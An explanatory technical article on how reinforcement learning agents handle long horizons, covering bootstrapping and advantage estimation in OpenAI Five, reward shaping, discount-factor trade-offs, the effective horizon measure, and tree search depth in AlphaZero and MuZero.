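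An update can also add up several real rewards before using an estimate. With two-step updates, the reward in this example reaches A in three games. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) note in *Transitive RL* that one-step learning needs a number of bootstraps proportional to the task's length, and that n-step updates divide this number by n. A 45-minute game of Dota 2 has about 20,000 steps but only 79 segments of 256 steps.

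Berner and colleagues describe passing the result back this way to train an extra output that predicted whether OpenAI Five would win. Only the last segment of a game contains the result, so for every other segment they used the network's own prediction at the end of the segment as the correct answer for all its earlier steps. They say they trained the value function in a similar way. If each round of training carries the result back by one segment, it takes 79 rounds to reach the opening. OpenAI Five trained for more than 220,000 rounds, which was ample time.

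### What the policy learns directly

The policy has to learn which actions to take more often. For this, the algorithm estimates each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. OpenAI Five used a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It adds up the TD errors that follow the action, giving less weight to later ones:

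Â = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + (γλ)³δ₃ + …

Here δ₀ is the TD error at the step of the action, δ₁ is the error one step later, and λ (lambda) is a second number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first TD error, so it depends heavily on the value function. With λ = 1, the sum equals the actual discounted return minus V(s). This sum doesn't depend on later value estimates, but it includes all the luck in the rest of the game. Schulman and colleagues found that λ = 0 introduced too much error when they trained simulated robots to walk, and that values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best.

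OpenAI Five set λ to 0.95. The weights then fade over about 1/(1−γλ) steps, which is 19.2 steps at its first discount setting and 19.9 at its last. (Berner and colleagues write the figure of 20 as 1/λ, but it is 1/(1−λ).) This direct trace therefore stayed under three seconds while the discount horizon increased from one minute to 14 minutes. The weight is below 5 percent after eight seconds and about two in a million by the end of a 256-step segment, so cutting the data there loses very little.

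Suppose an agent attacks when it should have retreated, and two seconds later its team loses two heroes. The value estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.4, because such losses have often led to defeat. Two seconds is 15 steps, so the drop counts against the attack with a weight of 0.46. The defeat itself may come 20 minutes later, when the weight is effectively zero, but the drop in the value estimate has already counted against the attack.

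The policy can therefore learn about effects more than a few seconds away only through the value function. If moving towards a tower leads to a reward a minute later, the value estimate has to rise when the heroes set out, or the move gets almost no credit. Schulman and colleagues point out that γ below 1 distorts the objective even if the value function is perfect, whereas λ below 1 introduces error only if the value function is inaccurate, so a three-second trace would be enough for any horizon if the value estimates were perfect.

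### Acting for a distant effect without a stored plan

If the agent in the five-position game can also step backwards, it can choose correctly at B by comparing the learned values of C (0.81) and A (0.656). It moves to C because of a reward three steps after that, but it doesn't need a record that D and E come next.

OpenAI Five doesn't even compare values during play, because training has already made the useful action more probable in that kind of situation. It can therefore choose an action for its effect many minutes later without storing a sequence of later actions in its parameters or memory.

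Bootstrapping could therefore explain why agents trained with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes won more games than those trained with a horizon of 3 minutes, even if their networks did not represent a plan.

### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping shortens the distance that bootstrapping has to cover, but it can also change what the agent learns to do. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward indefinitely.

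Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form starts with a *potential* Φ (phi), a number that the designer assigns to each state. For a step from s to s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs. If the potential is zero at the end of the game, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This amount is the same whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. A cyclist who rides away from the goal loses what the approach earned, and a loop brings no profit. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is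 harmless too.)

A good potential can remove the delay entirely. If Φ is set to the final values in the table for the five-position game, every correct step has a total reward of 0, including the last, where the potential of E cancels the reward of 1 for winning. A step back from B to A has a reward of 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.729, or about −0.14, so the agent gets an immediate penalty for a mistake that delays the win.

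Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with the potential as its initial value estimates. Schulman and colleagues show that generalised advantage estimation also uses this kind of shaping. If the potential is the learned value function, the shaped reward at each step is exactly the TD error.

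### OpenAI Five's hand-made rewards

The OpenAI team modelled its rewards loosely on this theory, but Berner and colleagues state that the "guarantees therein do not apply here". The reward for health comes close to the safe form, because a hero that loses health also loses the reward it gained by healing. The reward for gold is different, because an agent received 0.006 for each unit and kept that reward even if it later spent or lost the gold. Nothing cancelled the bonus at the end of the game, so a policy that collected more gold could score better than one that won more often.

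These rewards greatly shortened the delays. Killing one of the small computer-controlled soldiers immediately earned a total of about 0.4, mostly for the gold and experience it yielded. For buildings, the team gave two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building lost health and the rest when it fell. An agent attacking a tower therefore got feedback within seconds, well inside the direct trace, although the effect on the result of the game might be half an hour away.

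The team used its knowledge of Dota 2 to choose the rewards at the start of the project and made only minor changes afterwards, so part of the agent's apparent foresight came from its designers. The rewards also make some behaviour harder to interpret. For example, training directly rewarded OpenAI Five for gathering gold, so the gathering alone can't show that the agent treated gold as a means to winning.

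### Learning from wins and losses alone

OpenAI tested how much the extra rewards mattered in an earlier system that played one-against-one Dota. Its best agent had learned with shaped rewards for kills and similar events. In the experiment, another agent received a reward only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly stalled midway, which was unusual for the team's training runs. It still reached the level of semi-professional players, with a skill rating of 70 against 90 for the best agent. (These ratings aren't comparable with the 155 that a win-only agent reached in the five-against-five game.)

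The experiment shows that bootstrapping can carry the result of a game back to useful decisions without intermediate rewards. However, the agent learned much more slowly than one given those rewards and was a weaker player by the end of the run. OpenAI reported a single run on fairly modest hardware, so it is unclear whether the agent would eventually have caught up.

### Errors that compound

The main weakness of bootstrapping is that it passes back mistakes as well as rewards. If the estimate for E is too high, it makes the estimate for D too high, then the one for C, and so on.

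In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) derive how errors accumulate along a chain of states without discounting. The error in a state's value is exactly the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end. If these are random and nearly independent, many cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps, a typical one-step error of 0.01 then adds up to about 1, enough to confuse a draw with a win. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is 100. A network can therefore have a very small training error and still produce very inaccurate values for the opening.

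Discounting limits how much error builds up through bootstrapping, because errors far beyond the discount horizon have little weight. If OpenAI Five had bootstrapped after every step, independent errors would have added up to about 15 times the one-step error at its first discount horizon and 56 times at its last. Longer segments require fewer bootstraps, so less error builds up.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with a simulated combination lock. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and a mistake sends it back to the start. The paper compared one-step with 64-step updates on data that covered every state evenly. Both methods had similar TD errors, but the one-step value estimates were much further from the true values, and their error grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger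 networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test with a similar lock. When they lengthened it from 512 to 4,096 states, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold. The square-root rule predicts less than a threefold increase if the one-step errors stay the same size, so real networks can do far worse than the rule.

Longer updates could help, but they are less reliable when the data come from another policy. A 64-step update is calculated as if the agent would take the same 64 actions as in the recording, including the bad ones. When Xu and colleagues added a few wrong actions to the recordings, 64-step learning became much worse. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) reports that fixed-length updates make learning over long horizons steadier but obscure important short-range decisions.

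Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, found both problems in a task where a simulated humanoid must take thousands of steps to cross a giant maze. One-step updates never succeeded, four-step updates succeeded 38 percent of the time, and 64-step updates only 6 percent. Every reward is −1 or 0, so no true value can be positive, but in 14 of 15 one-step runs the average value estimate rose above zero and eventually passed 900.

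Their own method succeeded 76 percent of the time. It keeps one-step updates but adds a penalty when the estimates imply that acting optimally now is worse, on average, than following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally, which can't be true of correct values. Xu and colleagues instead extend an update through a recorded action only if its estimated value is at least as high as those of several alternatives. Across six robot tasks, their method succeeded 74 percent of the time on average, compared with 49 percent for the best standard method. Of its updates, 77 percent were still one step long and none exceeded six, so most of the benefit came from choosing which updates to extend.

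The problem was smaller for OpenAI Five than in these experiments. The experiments use Q-learning and related methods, which estimate the value of each action and usually bootstrap from the next action with the highest estimate, which tends to produce overestimates. They also begin with, or rely entirely on, recordings made by other policies. OpenAI Five's value function estimated how well its current policy would do, and its data came from very recent versions of that policy. The recorded actions were therefore close to what the current policy would do, so long segments added little bias. They did add noise, which the team averaged out over batches of up to three million steps.

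This solution requires an enormous number of new games. In small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the agent from becoming competent. They aimed to use each piece about once, which was feasible because even the June 2018 version of OpenAI Five played 180 years of Dota 2 against itself every day.

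## Why are agents often trained for a shorter horizon than the task has?

Learning over a long horizon takes a lot of data, and few researchers can generate as much as OpenAI did. Many therefore train agents with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate them. For example, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues point out in *POMRL* (2022) that researchers score Atari agents by total points, which corresponds to γ = 1, but typically train them with a smaller γ.

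A lower γ biases the agent towards the near future, but a decision can switch more than once as γ rises. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent comes to a fork and goes left when γ is very small or very large, and right in between. This happens if, say, the left branch gives a small reward now and a large one much later, while the right branch gives a moderate reward soon. Raising γ only part of the way can therefore make a decision worse.

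In return, a lower γ reduces variance, which is how much an estimate changes from one sample of games to the next. Suppose every reward includes independent random noise of the same size. The variance of the discounted return is then proportional to 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1−γ²), or about half the discount horizon when γ is near 1. Raising the horizon from one minute to 14 minutes would multiply the variance by about 14, so an agent that estimated returns from complete games would need about 14 times as many games for the same precision.

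### The best horizon grows with the data

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed this trade-off for an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. The agent builds the model by trying every action in every state n times and recording where each one leads. It then calculates the best policy for that model, using a discount factor γ of its choice. The policy is judged by how well it does in the real environment under the true discount factor, γ_eval.

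Let H be the planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), and H_eval the true one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

(H_eval − H) + 2H² √( ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n )

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and δ the probability that the bound fails. Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at the chosen γ, given the rewards. The first term is the bias, which disappears when H reaches H_eval. The second comes from errors in the model. It grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data.

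Π, the set of policies that could be optimal, also grows with γ. At γ = 0, the only policy that can be optimal is the one that takes the largest immediate reward in each state. As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could be optimal for some set of transitions. With more candidates, the agent is more likely to overfit by picking a policy that looks good only because of chance patterns in its data.

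For example, with 10 states, 2 actions, a true horizon of 100 steps, δ = 0.05 and Π at its maximum of 1,024, the second term is about 5.2H²/√n.

| Samples of each action in each state | Horizon with the lowest bound | Bound at that horizon | Bound at the full 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.6 steps | 95 | 522 |
| 40,000 | 19 steps | 90 | 261 |
| 1,000,000 | 96 steps | 52 | 52 |

Four times as much data doubles the best horizon. No policy can lose more than 100 here, so the bound is very loose and only the pattern is informative.

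The same pattern appeared in experiments on 1,000 randomly generated environments of this size. With between 5 and 50 recordings of ten steps each, the best γ rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65, which gives a horizon of under three steps in a task whose true horizon was 100. Jiang and colleagues also tested UCT, a search algorithm that samples possible continuations, on a benchmark called RockSample. An intermediate search depth always scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

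Random environments probably make short horizons look better than they are. Each action leads to one of five states by chance, so the effect of a bad choice fades within a few steps. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) derives a bound that takes such structure into account. A short horizon does little harm if the agent's actions barely affect which state comes next, or if all states are about equally valuable. Neither is true of Dota 2, where losing a building has consequences for the rest of the game. But the paper's results also support shorter horizons when the agent sees only part of the state, as it does in Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

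These theorems apply to OpenAI Five only by analogy, because it had no model of the game and used a neural network instead of a table of states. Still, Khetarpal and colleagues recommend raising γ slowly as an agent gains knowledge, and OpenAI's team arrived at a similar schedule by trial and error.

### Why a low discount factor can fail anyway

Starting with a low γ can ease the difficulty with data, but it often fails in practice. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes this approach as infeasible when a task is long and rewards are sparse. Bias is an obvious reason, but van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) found another in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*.

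One experiment used a row of 50 positions with rewards only at the two ends. Always moving left is best at any γ, so a low γ introduces no bias. Training repeatedly covered every action in every position, so the agent had enough data. The agent succeeded at every γ when it stored a separate value for each position. But when neighbouring positions shared parameters, as situations do in a neural network, it failed if γ was below some threshold, and more sharing raised that threshold.

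Van Seijen and colleagues attributed such failures to how much *action gaps* differ from one position to another. An action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. Researchers commonly blame small gaps instead, but multiplying all rewards by 100 made the gaps 100 times larger and didn't help. Adding 100 to every value made the gaps relatively smaller and did no harm.

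If moves always succeed and only the left end gives a reward, the gap is multiplied by γ with each step away from that end. Between the first position and the 49th, it shrinks 1.6-fold at γ = 0.99, 157-fold at γ = 0.9 and about 280-trillion-fold at γ = 0.5. Training usually minimises the average squared error, which may push the network towards similar precision everywhere. A network precise enough to detect the gap near the reward could then fail to detect it far away.

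To address this, they had the agent learn the logarithm of each value, which turns equal ratios into equal differences. The agent then solved the row of positions at low discount factors too. In tuning on six Atari games, the best γ was 0.99 for the standard version and 0.96 for the logarithmic one, so the best horizon fell from 100 steps to 25. Lowering γ further, for example to 0.5, did not help, so uneven gaps were not the only obstacle.

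The two accounts fit together because each isolates a different source of error. Jiang and colleagues' agents used tables and planned exactly, so their errors could come only from bias or too little data. Van Seijen and colleagues removed both problems and left only the network's limited precision. A game-playing agent faces all three. Lowering γ makes its estimates less noisy but makes decisions far from any reward harder to learn. Frequent shaped rewards ease the second difficulty because some reward is always close. This may be why OpenAI Five could begin with a horizon of only one minute.

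### When episodes outgrow the horizon

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a horizon that became too short as the task grew. The agents controlled a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for a solution by repeatedly varying its best attempt so far. The task, OneMax, was to find a hidden string of bits. At each step the agent chose how many variants to try, and its reward was the improvement minus the number of tests used.

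The usual γ of 0.99 gives a discount horizon of 100 steps. A good policy finishes in about 67 steps with 50 bits, but takes about 150 with 100 bits. At the start of the longer episode, the last third is therefore beyond the discount horizon. The table gives the average number of tests per bit for the best policy from each set-up, so lower is better. DDQN is a form of Q-learning, and PPO is the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five.

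| Method | γ | 50 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula derived from theory | none | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |
| DDQN, plain reward | 0.99 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| DDQN, plain reward | 1 | 4.93 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| DDQN, shifted reward | 0.99 | 4.92 | 5.44 | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| DDQN, shifted reward | 1 | 5.04 | 5.63 | 5.90 | 6.28 |
| PPO, plain reward | 0.99 | 5.53 | 6.67 | 7.81 | 8.53 |
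| PPO, plain reward | 1 | 5.55 | 6.64 | 7.65 | 8.49 |

With the plain reward and γ = 0.99, DDQN matched the formula at 50 bits but needed 37 percent more tests at 300. The decline alone is weak evidence that discounting was the cause, since larger problems may be harder for other reasons. But with γ raised to 1 and nothing else changed, DDQN beat the formula at every size, although learning remained fairly unstable.

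Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step, with the horizon still at 100 steps, worked just as well as lengthening the horizon. This "shifted" reward encourages exploration by making untried actions look better by comparison. Combining the shift with a longer horizon did worse than the shift alone, possibly because the constant can move the value estimates by up to 1/(1−γ) times its size, and at γ = 1 there is no such limit.

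PPO did badly at either setting. Dividing the reward by the number of bits helped on the smallest problems, but PPO still didn't beat the formula at 100 bits or more. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the variance of the returns, which rose steeply without discounting. This is consistent with OpenAI Five's success with PPO over long horizons, because the longest PPO runs on OneMax had 2 million steps in total, fewer than a single large batch for OpenAI Five.

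### How much look-ahead does a task need?

The discount horizon describes an agent's objective. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, propose a measure of the task itself. They call it the *effective horizon*, a name that other papers use for 1/(1−γ). It comes from a very simple learning procedure for games without randomness:

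1. At the first move, try each available action, then play at random until the game ends. Do this m times per action and average the total rewards.
2. Keep the action with the highest average.
3. Go on to the next move and repeat, until the whole game has a fixed sequence of actions.

This works if the actions that look best under random play are also the best under perfect play. If they aren't, the procedure can search k steps ahead by trying every sequence of k actions, playing at random after each one, and keeping the first action of the best sequence.

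With A actions and a game of T steps, the procedure takes T²Aᵏm steps of play. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A(m), the total is T² × A^H, where

H = k + log_A(m)

For each k, m is the smallest number of repetitions that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is the lowest H over all values of k. It combines the look-ahead with the number of samples needed to tell actions apart. If a game has 4 actions and 100 steps, and needs k = 1 and m = 64, then H is 1 + log₄ 64 = 4. The procedure takes 2.56 million steps, whereas the game has about 10⁶⁰ possible action sequences.

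A long delay before the reward doesn't necessarily make H large. Suppose each correct action adds one point, but the player receives all the points at the end. A correct first action still raises the average final score by one point, even if every later action is random, so looking one step ahead is enough. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and H is about as long as the game. Most games lie between these two cases. In chess, for example, taking an undefended queen improves a player's chances even if both sides then move at random.

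### How well the measure predicts learning

To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 games with complete tables of their states. It contains 67 versions of Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. The games last 10 to 200 steps and have no randomness. The team trained PPO and DQN, another form of Q-learning, on each game for up to 5 million steps.

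In 104 of the 155 games, always choosing the action with the best expected result under subsequent random play was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 77 percent of these games, but in only 29 percent of the others. The effective horizon also predicted how long learning would take. Its rank correlation with the number of steps needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, about as high as the correlation between the two algorithms' step counts (0.77). The best alternative measure, which ignores all rewards beyond a fixed window, had correlations of 0.69 and 0.58. This supports the view that random play carries useful information about later rewards.

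The measure predicted less well how much reward shaping would speed up learning, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. It also doesn't account for skills that transfer between situations. For a 15-second version of Pong, it implies about 5 billion steps of training, but PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000, presumably because each hit takes much the same skill.

A follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added randomness by giving each step a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the games, acting on the values of random play still achieved at least 95 percent of the best possible return. The team also built SQIRL, an algorithm that explores only at random, uses a neural network to estimate the results and looks at most five steps ahead. It solved 69 games,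 against 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. SQIRL solved 85 percent of the games that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. It needed much more tuning for each game, so the comparison favours it somewhat.

### Do these games resemble Dota 2 or StarCraft?

Success in a long game does not by itself show that an agent looked far ahead, because good actions may lead to better results than other actions even if the agent plays randomly afterwards. A low effective horizon means that the task requires little lookahead, but a trained agent could still look further ahead than it needs to.

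BRIDGE doesn't include Dota 2, StarCraft or anything much like them. Its longest games have 200 decisions, compared with about 20,000 in Dota 2, and none requires a strategy against a learning opponent. In BRIDGE's versions of Breakout, the look-ahead k needed for optimal play grows with the length of the game, from 3 steps in a 50-step game to 40 in a 70-step game and 105 in a 200-step game.

Full-length Atari games, which last up to 27,000 steps, are closer to Dota 2 in this respect. They have too many states to list in a complete table, so the team could only compare scores. The simple procedure with k = 1 beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and at least one of them in three more. So a one-step look-ahead can compete with deep reinforcement learning over half an hour of play, at least in games with frequent points and no hidden information.

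The evidence for strategy games is indirect and mixed. Laidlaw and colleagues note that before deep reinforcement learning, programs evaluated moves in Go and real-time strategy games by simulating play. But AlphaStar was weak when it trained without human data, which suggests that random play is a poor way to judge moves in StarCraft.

Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five had to rely on random play for long. The effective horizon can also be calculated using a trained policy in place of random play, and in BRIDGE this version predicted how much that policy would speed up PPO. Imitating human players probably shortened the look-ahead AlphaStar needed in the same way. OpenAI Five started from random parameters, but each update built on the values of its current policy. Once it could fight and gather gold competently, a good opening move could improve its results, even if random play would have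 wasted the advantage.

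## How far ahead do AlphaZero and MuZero search, and what does the search add?

In training, AlphaZero and MuZero run 800 short explorations, called simulations, before each move in chess, shogi or Go. In chess, they search perhaps ten moves ahead along the most promising lines, in a game that lasts about 80. A learned value function estimates the outcome from there. The search adds hundreds of rating points in chess and about two thousand in Go, but little in most Atari games.

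### One simulation, step by step

Both programs use *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which the current position is the root of a tree and each branch is a possible move. The name comes from older programs, which evaluated a position by playing quick, partly random games from it. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero developed. AlphaGo Zero replaced those games with a single neural network that outputs a policy and a value for any position.

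Each simulation has four steps:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score, then does the same from the next position, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation. The network processes the new position once and outputs its move probabilities and value.
4. Backup. The program retraces the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and includes the new value in each move's average. The sign flips at each step, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

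The score used for selection is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of earlier simulations that tried it, and N is the number that tried any move from that position. Q favours moves that have turned out well. The other term favours moves that the network considers likely but the search has neglected, and it shrinks as n grows. In the version that Schrittwieser and colleagues give for MuZero, c starts at 1.25 and reaches only 1.29 after 800 simulations.

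*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a typical case in which the network gives the highest probability to a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply and switches to a safer move. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The network gives capturing the pawn a probability of 0.6, castling 0.3 and a retreat 0.1. Values run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), untried moves have a Q of 0, c is 1.25, and N is treated as at least 1.

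| Simulation | Score: capture | Score: castle | Score: retreat | Line explored | Value of new position | New average for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.13 | capture | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.13 | capture, dangerous reply | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.18 | castle | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.22 | castle, first reply | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | castle, second reply | 0.15 | 0.15 |

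After five simulations, castling has three visits, the capture two and the retreat none. The program would castle, because it plays the move with the most visits. (During training it often picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visits, which makes the games more varied.) The capture's score has risen from 0.15 to 0.30, so the search will soon return to it and check whether the reply is as dangerous as it first looked.

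### How the search trains the network

The visit counts also tell the network what it should have preferred. Training adjusts the move probabilities p towards the search's visit shares π, and the value v towards the result of the game z. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the quantity to minimise is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

In the example, the network's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the visit shares are 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The second part of the formula comes to 0.93, and it would fall to 0.67 if the network matched the visit shares exactly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, and describes the same two targets for that project.

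The next time a similar position comes up, the network gives castling a higher probability from the start, so the new simulations can explore what happens after castling. Over many rounds, the network learns from far more searching than the program could do before any one move. In Atari, where games are much longer, MuZero trains the value by adding up ten steps of real rewards and then bootstrapping from the search's value estimate, rather than waiting for the final result.

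This process can be slow to learn long forced sequences. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training. A ladder is a series of forced captures that can run across the whole board, and human beginners learn about it early. People can follow a ladder by repeating a simple rule, whereas a search needs at least one simulation for each stone.

### Why 800 simulations don't reach the end of the game

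A *ply* is one move by one player. If the search explored b moves equally at every position, S simulations would reach a depth of about ln(S)/ln(b) plies. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, but a good policy gives most of them almost no probability, so the effective value of b is much smaller.

| Moves explored equally at each position | 50 simulations | 800 simulations | 100,000 simulations |
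|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.1 plies | 1.9 plies | 3.2 plies |
| 5 | 2.4 plies | 4.2 plies | 7.2 plies |
| 2 | 5.6 plies | 9.6 plies | 16.6 plies |

Without guidance from the policy, 800 simulations would cover barely one move by each player. If the policy narrows the choice to effectively two moves per position, they cover about ten plies, an eighth of a typical 80-ply game. Searching to the end of the game would still take about 10²⁴ simulations. Real trees are uneven, so a line of forced replies can go much deeper than the average.

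Reported depths roughly match this estimate, but they are poor evidence. Leela Chess Zero displays an average depth and the depth of its longest line. A chess forum post by Daarzyn7, *Leela's search depth and forced win/draw in chess arena*, gives 5/10 as an example for Leela and 12/25 for Stockfish, but doesn't give the number of simulations behind either figure. The units are also uncertain. In *Depth used from LC0 vs depth of Stockfish*, Romano (2019) asked on the project's mailing list whether Leela counts full moves while Stockfish counts plies. Jonathan Rosenthal replied that the two figures are not comparable at all, because the programs search in fundamentally different ways and neither examines every possibility.

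A search that reaches a depth of ten plies can therefore still skip moves within that depth. The developers of Leela Chess Zero acknowledge that, for such a strong player, it misses fairly shallow tactics. The selection formula is a likely reason. Suppose the leading move has an average value of 0.3 and the network gives another move a probability of 0.005. Under MuZero's settings, the second move's score after 800 simulations is only 0.18, so the search never tries it, even if it would win at once. During training, random noise added to the probabilities at the root occasionally causes the search to try such moves.

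AlphaZero uses a learned value to estimate the outcome of the game from the last positions in its search tree. Search depth therefore doesn't limit how far ahead a consequence can be and still influence the choice of move. AlphaZero can prefer a move for its effect 50 plies later if the network has learned to give a high value to the kind of position that tends to win.

### MuZero searches inside a learned model

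MuZero replaces the rules of the game with a learned model. One part of the network turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, a large array of numbers. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs the next hidden state and the expected reward. A third part outputs the policy and value for any hidden state. The search works much as in AlphaZero, except that in Atari the backup also adds the discounted rewards predicted along the path.

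To train the model, Schrittwieser and colleagues took a stretch of recorded play, encoded its first observation, and fed in the next five actions. At each of these five imagined steps, they compared the model's outputs with the real reward, the visit shares from the search, and the observed return. They did not require the hidden state to reproduce the board or the screen. Because the model isn't given the rules either, MuZero's search tree may include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, though MuZero soon learns to give moves that never occur a very low probability.

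MuZero's model is trained to predict five steps ahead. In board games, a narrow search with 800 simulations goes deeper than that, so MuZero routinely uses its model beyond the range covered in training. In Atari, five steps last a third of a second. MuZero runs 50 simulations per decision there, and even if all of them extended the same line, the search would reach only 3.3 seconds ahead. Its discount horizon in those games is 22 seconds, so most of the future that counts in its objective lies beyond its search.

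### What longer searches add

In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as it searched for longer. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with about 0.1 seconds of search per move and tested it with up to 10 seconds. It stayed as strong as AlphaZero, which had the exact rules, so errors in MuZero's learned model did little harm even in searches a hundred times longer than in training.

The gains in Atari were much smaller. Scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training, and that the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

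The MuZero paper also tests a version without search on Ms. Pacman. This version had the same network size and amount of training as MuZero but used Q-learning, as the model-free agent R2D2 does. It matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished far below it. The experiment both removed the search and changed the learning targets, so it can't separate their effects, and it covered only one game. With six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, MuZero still learned an effective policy, although more simulations gave much better results.

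### How strong is the network alone?

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search by having it play its most probable move. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full system with five seconds per move. These ratings imply that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. But it was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in 2015.

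Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They ran AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in three ways: playing the policy's top move, playing the legal move that led to the position with the best value, and searching with 400 simulations. Braun tested a small network trained for two and a half days on eight GPUs.

| Program | Policy alone | One-ply look-ahead with the value | Tree search |
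|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not tested | 5,185 (5 seconds) |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 (400 simulations) |
| Braun's program (chess) | 1,658 | not tested | 2,456 (100 simulations) |

Only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings share a scale. For those two programs, looking one ply ahead gives less than a third of the improvement that 400 simulations give, so searching deeper than one ply matters. Returns diminish, however, as the search grows. Beyond 100 simulations, successive tenfold increases raised the rating of Braun's program by 469, 189 and 137 points, to 3,251 at 100,000 simulations. If the search effectively considers two moves at each position, each tenfold increase adds the same depth, about 3.3 plies.

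### In MuZero, search matters mostly during training

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed the uses of search from MuZero one at a time to separate their effects. They tested eight tasks: three Atari-style games, three simulated bodies to control, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small 9×9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 percent and the full MuZero gets 100 percent.

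| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead for learning targets only | 46.7% |
| Full search for learning targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Full search for both | 90.3% |
| Full search for both, and when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came from better learning targets and better games to learn from. Searching at test time made a large difference only in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed pendulum upright.

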